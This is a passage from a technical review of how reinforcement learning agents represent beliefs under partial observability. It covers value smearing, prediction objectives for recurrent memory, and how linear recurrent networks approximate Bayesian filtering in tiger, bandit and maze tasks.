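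Across all the games, two other types of memory had almost identical average scores of 0.469 and 0.471 with the partial view. One had an observability gap 0.090 smaller than the other's, but its memory bias was 0.091 worse. It was apparently better at recovering missing information but harder to train, and neither difference shows in the average scores. All the memory types had a negative memory bias on average.

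The other two tools trace the influence of earlier screens. The researchers calculated how much a slight change to each pixel of an earlier screen would change an agent's current value estimates. They displayed the results as images and added them up to find what share of the total influence came from each part of an episode.

In the fully observable games, the current screen contains everything that matters, so earlier screens should not influence the agent's estimates. But the first two-thirds of an episode had a substantial influence in every game and with every type of memory, and even screens that showed nothing useful affected the estimates. The researchers call this "value smearing". It happened even though the agents had a direct connection that let them bypass memory. It also appeared with two other training methods and in a test where the agent only had to predict the immediate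 reward.

These influence measures are shares of a total, so old screens can have a large share even when all the influences are small. Earlier screens also often contain the same information as the current one, such as the layout of a board. An agent that gets the layout partly from memory will still be right as long as play continues as usual, which may be why training doesn't remove this reliance on memory.

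The researchers therefore altered the agents' histories to see whether their decisions changed. In one test, they added noise to a single earlier screen. In another, they shuffled the first few screens, keeping the images familiar but changing their order. This second test rules out that the image-processing part of the network had failed on a strange picture. Both changes affected the agents' value estimates and sometimes their chosen actions. In a pole-balancing game, a corrupted screen could still change the action 50 or 100 steps later.

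How long a disturbance should affect an agent's belief depends on the environment. If the tiger never moves, a misleading sound should affect the belief until other evidence outweighs it. If the tiger switches sides with probability 0.1 at each step, the effect should shrink by at least a fifth per step in silence and be negligible after 50 steps. Changed decisions are therefore hardest to justify in fully observable games, where the agent should ignore history. In partially observable games, a noisy screen may be impossible under the game's rules, and Bayes' rule doesn't define a belief after an impossible observation.

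Wang and colleagues suggest that smearing may partly explain the cost of adding memory, but they note that causation is hard to prove.

### A correct belief and a wrong decision

A memory state has many dimensions, and a probe can read the belief from some of them while the agent's decisions depend on others as well. Take an agent facing the tiger with one decision left. Suppose its memory contains the correct belief b that the tiger is on the left, and also a number n left over from some irrelevant earlier observation. It estimates the value of opening the right-hand door as

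$$110b - 100 + 20n,$$

although the correct value is 110b − 100. Listening is worth −1.

If n stays between −0.1 and 0.1 during training, the error is at most 2. The correct value of opening the door is −6.5 after one sound on the left and 6.7 after two, so the agent still makes the right choice both times, and there is little pressure during training to remove the extra term. If an unusual observation then sets n to −1, the estimate after two sounds on the left falls to −13.3 and the agent keeps listening, even though a probe would still read the correct belief of 0.97. If n is +1, the agent opens the door after only one sound.

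Reducing the λ-discrepancy pushes the memory to keep what value estimates need, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the memory from keeping irrelevant history too. A memory that keeps both can have a λ-discrepancy of zero.

An unusual observation could also damage the belief itself, if it puts the memory in a state from which the network never learned to update correctly. An experimenter could tell the two failures apart by probing the memory after the unusual observation. If the probe recovers the correct belief but the action is wrong, the agent is using its memory incorrectly. If the probe recovers a wrong belief, the update has failed. Wang and colleagues changed the agents' observations but didn't probe for beliefs, so their results don't distinguish between the two.

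Editing the belief directly would test more precisely whether the agent uses it. Allchin's experiment on GRU agents comes close, but it changed the encoded state of the world rather than a graded belief. Foucault and Meyniel edited a graded quantity, the certainty of an estimate, but in networks that predicted sequences and took no actions.

A full experiment on the tiger agent would edit b and n separately. Editing b should change which door the agent opens, and editing n should change nothing. An agent that passed only the first test would be using its belief, but other contents of its memory could still override that belief.

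## Adding a prediction objective to recurrent agents

The λ-discrepancy improves an agent's memory by comparing two estimates of value, so the training signal still comes only from reward. Another approach is to train the memory to predict what the agent will observe next. In a short 2018 paper, *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*, Moreno, Humplik and colleagues at DeepMind argued that reward alone may be too weak a signal for a recurrent agent to form a good belief. They also trained their agents to output a probability distribution over the state of the world. One version had access to the true state during training and earned clearly more reward than an agent without the extra task. Another version learned only from its own observations, and the gain was modest.

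Designers can rarely show an agent the true state, so the second version matters more in practice. In 2025, Kuo and colleagues tested a method derived from it on tasks where they could calculate the correct belief. They used the two-way simulation test to compare that belief with the agents' internal activity.

### What prediction demands of a memory

In the tiger problem, the reward for listening is −1 whatever the agent hears, so an agent that listens learns about the tiger only from the sounds. If the agent believes with probability b that a stationary tiger is on the left, and listening is 85% accurate, the probability that the next sound comes from the left is 0.15 + 0.7b. Beliefs of 0.85 and 0.97 give probabilities of 0.745 and 0.829. Every belief gives a different probability, so a network that always predicts this probability correctly must have the belief in its memory in some form.

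Maximizing reward requires less information about the agent's belief than predicting observations does. Being 85% sure that the tiger is on the left has the same value as being 85% sure that it is on the right, so a value estimate doesn't need to distinguish the two beliefs. Choosing an action does, but the same action is best over a range of beliefs. The agent also learns about the tiger from reward only when it opens a door, while it hears a sound each time it listens.

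In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this. If an agent updates its memory step by step, and that memory determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation, then the memory is an information state in Subramanian and colleagues' sense. Every information state contains enough information to determine the optimal action values. Neither implication holds in reverse.

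The theorem doesn't limit what else a predictive memory may contain, so a complete list of the sounds would also qualify. To get a memory close to the belief alone, the designer also has to discourage the network from storing other information.

### The two agents

Kuo and colleagues gave both agents a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units, depending on the task. A small policy network reads the narrow layer and chooses the action. The reward signal trains the whole reward-only agent end to end, but it trains only the policy network in the predictive agent. The predictive agent's recurrent and narrow layers learn only from prediction, although the policy's actions determine which situations they learn from.

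The predictive agent's narrow layer is also probabilistic. Half its units give the means of a few normally distributed variables and the other half give their variances. Call this distribution q_t and a random sample from it m_t. Two small decoder networks receive m_t and the agent's action a_t, and predict the next observation and the next reward. Training maximises

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_{m_t \sim q_t}\big[\log p(o_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) + \log p(r_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t)\big] - 0.01\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}) \Big).$$

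The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gave to the observation that followed. The second is the same quantity for the reward. The third is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous distribution to the new one, which adds a small penalty whenever a new input changes the narrow layer. If an input doesn't improve the predictions, the objective favors leaving the distribution unchanged. At the first step, the penalty compares q with a standard normal distribution.

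Kuo and colleagues chose this penalty to imitate a Bayesian filter, but it leaves out the filter's prediction step. As a result, it discourages a correct belief about a moving tiger from drifting towards 0.5 when the agent hears nothing. The distribution q_t describes a few abstract variables rather than the belief itself, and their variance need not match the agent's uncertainty about the tiger, so the researchers still needed a translation test.

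### Six families of tasks

The fixed bandit is the win-or-lose task that Mikulik and colleagues used, extended to 40 steps. It tests whether an agent can balance trying arms against exploiting the better one. In the changing bandit, each arm gives a reward 90% of the time in its good state and 10% of the time in its bad state. Each arm switches state with probability 0.1 at each of 300 steps, so the agent has to keep discounting old evidence. In one variant, the second arm's two rates are only 60% and 40%. In another, the second arm switches with probability 0.5 at each step, which makes its past rewards useless for predicting future ones.

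The fixed tiger task tests whether an agent will give up reward to gather evidence before it acts. In the changing tiger task, the tiger switches sides with probability 0.1 per step, so the agent must also allow for evidence going out of date. Both tasks have an easier version, in which listening is 80% accurate, and a harder one, in which it is 70% accurate.

The oracle bandit tests deliberate exploration. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means arm 3 is the winner. An episode has six pulls. Before discounting, an agent that pulls the oracle first and then the winning arm collects 25.55 on average, while one that searches the ten arms in turn collects 14.4.

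In the last task, the agent drives a cart along a track towards a goal at either +1 or −1. Its only clue is a reward based on a noisy reading of its distance from the goal. This task extends the comparison to continuous observations and actions.

### Reading the belief and rebuilding the layer

Both agents came close to the best possible return on every task except the oracle bandit and the harder changing tiger, but their narrow layers differed. The table shows the trained agents' state errors from the simulation test, multiplied by 100, with the reward-only agent first in each pair.

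| Task | Narrow layer to belief | Belief to narrow layer | Belief to recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bandit | 5.41 / 1.77 | 5.38 / 0.81 | 11.43 / 21.37 |
| Changing bandit, similar arms | 0.19 / 0.21 | 2.38 / 1.09 | 10.26 / 4.86 |
| Fixed tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 / 0.31 | 8.04 / 2.92 | 24.95 / 28.31 |
| Changing tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 / 0.10 | 6.27 / 1.78 | 29.50 / 14.39 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 / 0.08 | 51.29 / 2.33 | 53.72 / 39.33 |
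| Hidden-goal cart | 2.35 / 0.24 | 30.51 / 13.16 | 36.02 / 32.78 |

In the tiger tasks, the belief was at least as easy to read from the reward-only agent as from the predictive one, so the reward-only agent also encoded the belief. The predictive agent's advantage lies mainly in the second column of errors, because its narrow layer contained less that the belief couldn't account for. A probe alone would have shown little difference between the agents in these tasks, or a slight one favoring the reward-only agent.

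The second column needs some caution because its errors are in the units of each layer's own activity. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled their memory states to a common variance, but Kuo and colleagues don't mention doing so. A layer with a smaller range of activity would get a lower error for that reason alone.

The output errors for the same direction avoid this problem because they measure the change in return. In the easier changing tiger task, the error was 2.01 for the reward-only agent and 1.99 for the predictive one, on the same multiplied scale. The reward-only agent could apparently act without any extra information its layer held there. In the harder fixed tiger task, the gap was wider, with an error of 3.06 for the reward-only agent and 1.09 for the predictive one.

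Neither agent's recurrent layer came close to the minimal belief, and in the two fixed tasks in the table, the predictive agent's recurrent layer had the higher error. This matters because the recurrent layer is the agent's memory, while the narrow layer is a summary that the agent computes afresh at each step and never feeds back. Two histories with the same belief can therefore give the same summary but leave the memory in different states, so their summaries may differ after later inputs. The predictive agent learned something closer to a good readout of the belief than to a memory that consists of the belief. Unlike an experimenter's probe, though, this readout is part of the agent and is the policy network's only input.

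### The two tasks that only one agent solved

In the oracle bandit, the reward-only agent learned to consult the oracle first but then used the answer inconsistently. The structure of the task suggests why. Payoffs are the only feedback for both the reward-only and the predictive agent, but the two use them differently. After the oracle's answer, an agent that follows it can expect 5 per pull whichever arm is the winner, so estimating value accurately doesn't require remembering which arm that is. Only the policy's training signal rewards remembering the arm, and that signal is weak until the policy has begun to act on the answer. The predictive agent has to predict what each arm it tries will pay. If the oracle's answer is 0.3, arm 3 will pay 5 and arm 4 will pay 1, so forgetting the answer makes both predictions worse.

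Once the oracle has answered, however, no uncertainty remains. The task tests whether the agent can remember a number and use it to choose an action, so it is more like the T-Maze than the Tiger problem.

The harder changing tiger task does require weighing evidence. Because sounds are only 70% accurate and the tiger keeps moving, even an endless run of sounds from the left can't raise the belief that the tiger is there above about 0.92. An agent with one decision left should open a door only when its belief is above 0.9, so opening is worthwhile in a very narrow range and a slightly wrong belief reduces the agent's reward.

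Neither failure proves that reward alone cannot teach these tasks, because a better-tuned reward-only agent might have solved both. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) compared carefully tuned reward-only agents with six specialised methods. The reward-only agents learned faster and performed better at the end of training in 18 of 21 environments. Kuo and colleagues gave both their agents a basic recurrent layer, apparently without the gates that made a large difference in Foucault and Meyniel's networks.

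### Do better beliefs generalise better?

Kuo and colleagues took agents trained on the changing tiger with 70% accurate listening and tested them at 80%, with no further training. The predictive agent's return was −15.94 and the reward-only agent's was −25.56. The researchers attribute the difference to better representations.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the reward-only agent had failed to learn the 70% task and so began the test with a worse policy. The scores are also hard to interpret. If returns are discounted as the study describes, an agent that only listened would score −15.7 in a 30-step episode and −17.4 in a 40-step one, the shortest and longest lengths used. The predictive agent did about as well as that. Its stored update rule also can't have been quite right for the new task. Three sounds in a row from the left should raise the belief to 0.95 at 80% accuracy,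 but only to 0.88 at 70%. An agent still using the 70% rule would be too cautious, but this would lower its score only slightly.

In a second test, the researchers trained agents on oracle bandits where the winning arm was always one of arms 1 to 5, then moved it to arms 6 to 10 and continued training. The predictive agent learned the new arms significantly faster. This is a practical benefit, but the test doesn't establish how much of it came from a better starting representation and how much from having a prediction signal while relearning.

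A fairer test would compare agents that do equally well on the training task, and one of Allchin's comparisons comes close. On a hidden-state task called mod_5, agents that received informative observations earned a reward of 0.90 without a prediction loss and 0.93 with one. Outside the training distribution, the prediction loss raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80 and made the state easier to decode. However, there were only five runs, and the out-of-distribution reward with the prediction loss varied a good deal between them. A different prediction loss did not help on two easier tasks and sometimes lowered reward.

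An accurate belief is also not always in a form that a policy can use. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, isolated this problem by supplying the belief as a set of weighted samples and varying only the encoder, the network that compressed the belief for the policy. In one task, the agent had to name a hidden whole number. With an attention-based encoder trained only through the policy's reward, it succeeded 22% of the time. Success rose to 62% when the encoder was first trained to reconstruct the belief, and to 87% when it was instead first trained to predict the probability of each number. In two tasks where the agent had to compare clusters of samples to find a buried survivor, first training the encoder on reconstruction helped very little.

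### Which parts of the design matter

The predictive agent differs from the reward-only one in three ways: it predicts, its narrow layer is noisy and penalised for changing, and the reward signal doesn't reach its memory. Kuo and colleagues removed the last two features in turn.

Training the memory on reward as well as prediction did not consistently reduce errors, which fell slightly on the fixed bandit task and rose on the cart task. Training on prediction alone was therefore enough to form the representation in these tasks, and the benefit did not come mainly from excluding reward from the memory's training.

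Removing the penalty increased the error much more in some tasks. In the oracle bandit, the error in reading the belief from the narrow layer rose from 0.08 to 24.4, on the table's scale. In the harder changing tiger task, the output error for the same direction rose from 2.05 to 27.92, and it varied so much between runs that some probably failed outright.

But in the changing bandits, the narrow layer did at least as well without the penalty. When the arms were similar, removing the penalty reduced the error in predicting the narrow layer from the belief, from 1.09 to 0.45. Beliefs in these bandits should change at every step, even for an arm the agent hasn't pulled, so penalizing change may not have helped. The results for the cart were mixed. Without the penalty, the error in predicting the belief from the narrow layer rose from 0.24 to 1.75, while the error in the other direction fell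 from 13.16 to 3.22.

Kuo and colleagues didn't test a reward-only agent with the same noisy, penalised layer, so we can't tell how much of the cleaner representation comes from prediction and how much from compression. The layer's width doesn't explain the difference, because the reward-only agent's layer was just as narrow. In the oracle bandit, they also varied the size of the predictive agent's belief layer from 1 to 32. Sizes of 1 and 2 were too small, and all larger sizes worked about equally well.

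### What prediction stores needlessly, and what it overlooks

If old tigers growl more deeply than young ones, an agent that has to predict sounds should remember the tiger's age, even though age doesn't affect which door it should open. Similarly, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to their mazes that were irrelevant to the task, though each reading helped predict the next. Their Q-learning agents mostly lost that information, which a prediction objective would reward them for keeping.

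Unpredictable detail causes a different problem. Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 channels of pure noise to the observations of simulated robots. Past noise did not help predict future noise, so remembering it was useless, but training still pushed the network to predict it. As the noise increased, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted only their own next internal state. Agents trained on reward alone did worst, even though their objective did not require them to predict the noise. In 20 gridworlds where reward came only at the end of a successful episode, however, predicting observations worked best on average.

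Memories trained only on prediction can also omit things that matter. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) trained such memories in 3D rooms containing two objects. When touching an object had no effect, the memory no longer held its position once the agent looked away. When touching it sent the agent back to its starting point, the memory kept the object's position. If the agent had seen only one of the two objects, a separate decoder could recover a spread of possible positions for the other that excluded places the agent had already checked. These memories represented uncertainty, but only about things that would noticeably change what the agent saw. They could omit a small object worth a large reward, which is a good reason to predict reward as well, as Kuo and colleagues do.

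### Looking one step ahead

Kuo and colleagues predicted only the next step, which is enough in theory. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) point out in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* that the probability of any future sequence is a product of one-step predictions, so a memory that gets every one of them right can predict the whole future.

In practice, predicting the next observation can give memory a very weak training signal. When an agent walks through a city, the last few frames almost determine the next one, and a map of the streets adds hardly anything to the prediction. A map becomes useful for predicting what the agent will see after it has turned several corners. Gregor and colleagues trained memories to predict further ahead, given the agent's future actions, and then decoded the agent's position and a map of the city. Both could be decoded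 more accurately as the horizon grew, up to a point. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with a method that learns to pick out the true future observation from false ones. In their maze, extending the horizon from 1 step to 30 cut the error in decoding the agent's position from 0.638 to 0.182. But a network that predicted every pixel of the next frame had an error of 0.178, so the best horizon depends on how much detail the prediction requires. In work on planning, *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) also replaces the one-step loss of an existing world model with predictions over several horizons.

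This weakness does not show up in the tiger and bandit tasks, because they offer no such shortcut. The last sound is a poor guide to the next one, and the agent predicts better by combining all the sounds so far. The tasks are also so small that every one can be solved exactly, and the largest belief in the study has only ten entries. The researchers leave larger state spaces and longer prediction horizons to future work. With a city or a 3D maze, an experimenter can check whether the memory contains a map, but usually has no exact belief to compare it with.

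## What linear recurrent memory can and cannot compute

Most of the networks so far have been LSTMs and GRUs, whose update rules are too complicated to analyse by hand. Many newer sequence models and reinforcement learning agents use a simpler update. A linear recurrent network multiplies its old memory state by a matrix and adds an encoded version of the latest input:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + \phi(x_t).$$

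The encoder φ and the output layers that read the memory can be nonlinear. In "time-varying" versions, the matrix A also depends on the input. Only the effect of the old memory on the new one has to be linear.

This makes training fast because a computer can process the steps in parallel, whereas an LSTM has to take them one at a time. Two successive updates combine into one update of the same form, with matrix A₂A₁ and input A₂φ₁ + φ₂. A computer can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then merge the results, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds.

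Linear memories also do well on reinforcement learning tasks where the agent can't see the whole state. This is puzzling, because the Bayesian filter that an ideal agent would use is not linear.

### The missing division

Most of the filter is linear. The prediction step takes weighted sums of the old belief's entries. The weighting step multiplies each entry by the probability of the new observation in that state, and a matrix that depends on the input can do this. Only the final division is nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the old belief.

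A network could carry the undivided weights in memory and leave the division to its output layer, but the weights can become too small to store. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system is equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3. At each step, it moves to state 1 with probability 1/2, and an observation then rules out state 1. The correct belief returns to one half each for states 2 and 3 every time, but the undivided weights go from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. After about 150 rounds, they are too small for the standard 32-bit number format, and the memory holds only zeros.

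Doubling the weights after each observation would fix this example. In general, the right factor depends on how much of the current belief the observation rules out, but the matrix can depend only on the input. Siems and colleagues conclude that stable tracking appears infeasible for a linear memory without a nonlinear rescaling step or a limit on which observations can occur.

They also considered a smaller memory for lists whose elements get shuffled. It stores the probability of each element being in each position, rather than a probability for every possible order. For ten elements, that takes 100 numbers instead of 3.6 million. When a program prints the contents of one position, the encoder can write a 1 directly into the memory, replacing any weight that had faded. This works if the program prints every element now and then. If the network has to infer an element's position by elimination,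 the element's weight still halves each time and eventually vanishes.

### The filter in logarithms

Engineers have long avoided vanishing weights by storing logarithms. Let w be the logarithm of the undivided weights. The filter for a world without actions then becomes

$$w_t(s') = \log \sum_s T(s' \mid s)\, e^{w_{t-1}(s)} + \log O(o_t \mid s').$$

To get the belief back, the output layer applies a softmax, which exponentiates every entry and divides by the total:

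$$b_t(s) = \frac{e^{w_t(s)}}{\sum_{s''} e^{w_t(s'')}}.$$

Taking logarithms turns each observation's update into an addition. Halving a weight, for example, subtracts 0.69 from its logarithm. But the prediction step, which was linear in the weights, becomes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

This difficulty disappears when each state always leads to one particular next state and no two states lead to the same one, so that each step only permutes the states. The sum then has a single term, and the logarithm cancels the exponential. The update is therefore exactly linear, since it only rearranges the old entries of w and then adds the new evidence.

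For example, suppose the tiger changes doors before every sound. The agent can store a single number, the log-odds that the tiger is on the left. This number starts at 0, and a sound from the left adds log(0.85/0.15), or 1.735. The tiger then moves, so the agent multiplies the number by −1, which is the matrix in this example. If the next sound comes from the right, the log-odds become −1.735 − 1.735 = −3.47, so the agent is 97% sure the tiger is on the right.

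In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues proved that a linear memory can reproduce the log-weights exactly whenever transitions are deterministic, even if some states lead to the same next state. Their proof uses the fact that a deterministic world soon settles into a set of states that it visits in fixed cycles, after which each step permutes those states. Until then, the encoder has to supply corrections based on the time step and the last few observations. The researchers note that this encoder is unlike those in common use, and they leave open how well an ordinary network could approximate it.

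An agent can be uncertain about the current state even when transitions are deterministic, because it may not know the initial state and its observations may be noisy. Its belief can therefore take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the result more interesting than accurate tracking in the deterministic T-Maze, where the correct belief was always certain.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Siems and colleagues provide some evidence that training can find them, at least when there is no uncertainty to track. They trained networks with 280 million parameters to predict the text of Python sessions. Each command in a session reshuffled five variables, and occasional printouts showed part of the result. A linear network called DeltaNet learned to track the variables in all five training runs, and still tracked them in sessions longer than those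 it was trained on.

Tracking swaps required matrices with eigenvalues down to −1. Swapping two entries reverses the sign of the difference between them, and a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1 can't do that. The version of DeltaNet restricted to that range failed. In the successful network, one component in the twelfth layer appeared to do the tracking. When the researchers restricted the eigenvalues of that component alone, accuracy fell sharply. Restricting the other components in that layer had no effect.

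### When the tiger moves at random

If the tiger switches sides with probability 0.1, each new belief mixes two old ones, and the logarithm no longer cancels. When the log-odds are L, the prediction step changes them to

$$\log \frac{0.9\,e^{L} + 0.1}{0.1\,e^{L} + 0.9}.$$

A linear memory would have to multiply the log-odds by the same factor every time, but the correct factor depends on the agent's confidence, as it does in the mouse task with switching blocks.

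| Belief | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.201 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 1.735 | 1.266 | 0.73 |
| 0.970 | 3.469 | 1.954 | 0.56 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 2.188 | 0.32 |

However sure the agent was before a possible switch, it can be at most 90% sure afterwards, so the log-odds after this step never exceed 2.197. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) describes the ideal rule for a changing world as a leaky accumulator with non-absorbing bounds, meaning that old evidence fades and confidence levels off, but new evidence can always change the agent's mind. The study found that people learned how often the world changed, though imperfectly, and made decisions consistent with this rule.

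A fixed factor can cause serious mistakes. Suppose the memory always multiplies by 0.73, the correct factor after one sound. After a long run of sounds from the left, its belief settles at 0.998, while the correct belief settles at 0.977. If the next sound comes from the right, the correct belief drops to 0.57, but the linear memory's belief is still 0.95. An agent relying on the linear memory with one decision left would open the right-hand door and lose about 38 points on average.

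A factor of 0.54 does much better. It gives the correct belief after a long run and after the first contradictory sound. After a single sound, however, the memory's belief is too weak, falling to 0.72 before the next sound instead of 0.78. It then predicts another sound from the left with probability 0.65 instead of the correct 0.70. This error adds very little to the prediction loss.

This helps to explain how a linear network can predict well without filtering exactly. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models*, a paper from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, studied symbol sequences from hidden Markov models whose optimal predictions the researchers could calculate. They used purely linear recurrent networks with a softmax at the output. They designed some by hand to approximate the Bayesian filter and trained others on the sequences. Both kinds came close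 to optimal prediction. The trained networks also recovered low-dimensional representations of the state probabilities, although the researchers never showed them the states.

The result supports the claim that a memory can carry much of the belief without a nonlinear update. But the tiger example shows that predictions can be near-optimal even when the beliefs are noticeably wrong at some levels of confidence.

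Randomness isn't always an obstacle either. If the state is a set of continuous quantities that change linearly, with normally distributed noise in both the changes and the observations, the exact filter is the Kalman filter. The belief is a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the old mean and the new observation, and whose spread doesn't depend on the observations. The irrelevant variables that Lambrechts and colleagues added to their maze had a filter much like this.

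For such systems, *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and Maynard-Zhang, 2026) studies the training of linear networks that predict the next observation from a fixed number of earlier ones. The paper proves that training has no bad local minima and that, with enough data, the network's middle layer approximates the Kalman filter's estimate of the state, up to a change of coordinates. The network is not given the states or the rules of the system. However, the estimate is only the mean of the belief. Once the filter has settled, the belief's spread is constant, so the network has no changing uncertainty to represent.

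### Finding the most likely state

Between the deterministic world and the randomly moving tiger are worlds that usually follow a fixed rule but occasionally break it. Zhao and colleagues write the transition matrix of such a world as D + εQ, where D is deterministic and ε is a small number that sets how often exceptions occur. If D is a permutation P, their adaptive logit filter is

$$w_t = (1-\delta)\,P\,w_{t-1} + \delta \log O(o_t \mid \cdot\,).$$

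At each step, the filter rearranges its old log-weights by the usual rule, multiplies them by 1 − δ, and mixes in the new evidence. It therefore averages the evidence from roughly the last 1/δ steps. A small δ protects well against noise but makes the filter slow to respond to an exception to the rule. With δ = 1, the filter uses only the latest observation.

The researchers proved that the filter's most likely state is almost always the true one when exceptions are rare enough, provided that δ shrinks towards zero more slowly than ε. The proof divides errors into two kinds. Either an exception happened too recently for the average to catch up, which has a probability of roughly ε/δ, or the observations were misleading for the whole averaging period, which becomes exponentially less likely as 1/δ grows.

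Setting δ = λ/log(1/ε) for a suitable constant λ balances the two and gives an error rate of order ε log(1/ε). With λ = 0.7, the filter averages over about 7 steps when ε is 0.01 and about 10 when ε is 0.001. The exact nonlinear filter has an error rate of the same order, so it can improve on the linear one only by a constant factor as ε shrinks. The proof assumes that every observation is possible in every recurring state, and that any two of those states are eventually distinguishable from the observations.

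A simulation agreed with the theorem. The world had two states and normally switched between them at every step, and the observations were 90% accurate. For each of 23 values of ε between 1/250 and 1/30, the researchers ran the filter 20,000 times and recorded how often it was wrong after 1,000 steps. With δ = √ε or δ = 0.7/log(1/ε), the error rate shrank towards zero as exceptions became rarer, and the second choice did slightly better. With δ = ε², the filter adapted too slowly and its error rate didn't approach zero.

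The discussion so far concerns identifying the most likely state, which is a weaker requirement than computing the correct belief. Suppose the tiger rarely moves and the filter starts at even odds. The filter's log-odds are a weighted average of the evidence from individual sounds, so they can never exceed 1.735. Even after a hundred sounds from the left, the softmax gives a belief of at most 0.85. The filter has correctly identified the tiger's side, but an agent that used this number as its belief would never reach the 0.9 it needs to open a door.

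A policy network could learn to correct the scale by dividing w by δ, which turns the average back into a sum. But the memory would still discount old evidence by a fixed factor, which leads to the errors shown in the table. In another two-state example, with ε = 0.005, Zhao and colleagues found that their filter's log-weights differed clearly from the optimal ones, although the filter still identified the state well.

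### Actions and a small game

When the agent's actions affect the world, the filter needs a different permutation for each action. Zhao and colleagues extended both of their results to this case. The first extension requires every action to permute the states exactly, while the second also allows actions that nearly do. Many actions merge states instead. For example, an agent that walks towards a wall in a corridor ends up beside the wall whether it started there or one square away. The new belief for that square is the sum of two old beliefs, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the logarithms. They found no easy extension to actions that merge states.

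They tested the second result in RingWorld, a game with 12 positions on a ring. The agent chooses to move one or two steps in either direction, and overshoots or falls short with probability 0.05 each. It sees only which of four beacons has the strongest signal, not its own position. This is a noisy clue, because a beacon right beside the agent is only about seven times as likely to be the strongest as one on the opposite side. Two positions give a reward and three give a penalty.

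The researchers trained agents with four kinds of memory. The first two were the exact filter and the adaptive filter, both built from the true rules of the game, so only the policy and value networks had to learn. The third was S5, a standard linear recurrent layer. The fourth was a version of the adaptive filter with learnable parameters.

The exact filter gave the best returns, but only after a softmax turned its log-weights into a belief. Without the softmax, the log-weights became increasingly negative as the game went on, and training was slow and unreliable. The adaptive filter's log-weights stayed within a fixed range, and its agents quickly learned to play well without a softmax. But it was vulnerable to noise. In one recorded game, an unlikely beacon signal twice led it to the wrong position, while the exact filter was right both times.

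Among the memories learned from scratch, the learnable filter did better than an S5 layer with the same 12 memory units. S5 needed 256 units to match it, and still fell short of the two hand-built filters. The learnable filter's encoder had 48 parameters, compared with 33,280 for the larger S5 network. These results show that a structure based on filtering makes a useful memory easier to learn. Because the comparison was between returns, it doesn't show whether the S5 network's memory came to resemble a filter.

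Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only nearly deterministic worlds. They point out that memory matters less at the other extreme. If the tiger switched sides with probability 0.5 at every step, old sounds would be useless. The theory does not cover the worlds in between, such as the one where the tiger moves with probability 0.1, in which old evidence is useful and the correct rate of forgetting changes with the agent's confidence.

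### Memories that keep the whole history

A linear memory doesn't have to store log-odds, or anything else that resembles a belief. It could keep a record of the observations and leave the calculation to the output layers. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, studied a very simple memory of this kind, a running average of past observations:

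$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, y_t.$$

Here y is a list with a 1 for the current observation and a 0 for every other possible observation, and λ sets how slowly the memory fades. If the state of the world usually stays the same, Zhao and colleagues' adaptive filter is a weighted sum of the numbers in this trace, with λ = 1 − δ.

Although the trace is an average, it usually preserves the order of events. For example, when λ = 1/2, the number in the trace that records sounds on the left is 0.375 after left-left-right and 0.75 after right-left-left. In binary these are 0.011 and 0.110, whose digits after the point give each history backwards, with 1 for left and 0 for right. Eberhard and colleagues proved that the trace preserves every finite history exactly for any rational λ between 0 and 1 if the observation vectors are linearly independent, as they are in this encoding. For infinitely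 long histories, the guarantee requires λ to be below 1/2.

In principle, an output layer could calculate the exact belief about the randomly moving tiger from this trace, which is the simplest form of the reservoir effect. The limits on linear memory therefore concern how much of the calculation its update can do, not what information it can hold.

In practice, the output layer must be able to distinguish the traces of different histories. Two histories that share their last m observations have traces at most √2·λ^m apart, so distinguishing them may require an extremely steep output function, which networks learn less easily than a gentle one. At the junction of a T-Maze with a corridor of length 50, the first observation contributes almost nothing to the trace if λ = 1/2, but about 0.7% if λ = 0.98, which is easy to detect.

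Eberhard and colleagues measured how hard learning is by the size of the set of functions the learner has to search. For λ below 1/2, a trace is no easier to learn from than a window of recent observations, but for larger values it can be much easier. In the T-Maze, the difficulty grows exponentially with the corridor's length for a window, but only polynomially for a trace. Larger values of λ also suit worlds where observations are unreliable and the state rarely changes, because averaging then helps the agent.

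The researchers tested this with an agent that drifts at random among 1,001 positions. Half the time it observes which of 11 segments it is in, and otherwise the observation is random. A linear value estimate needs 11 weights to use a trace, but 14,641 to use a window, one for each possible window of four observations. The trace gave clearly more accurate estimates. In the T-Maze, agents with two traces, one of them just the current observation, also handled longer corridors than agents with a window.

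### Updates derived from a filter

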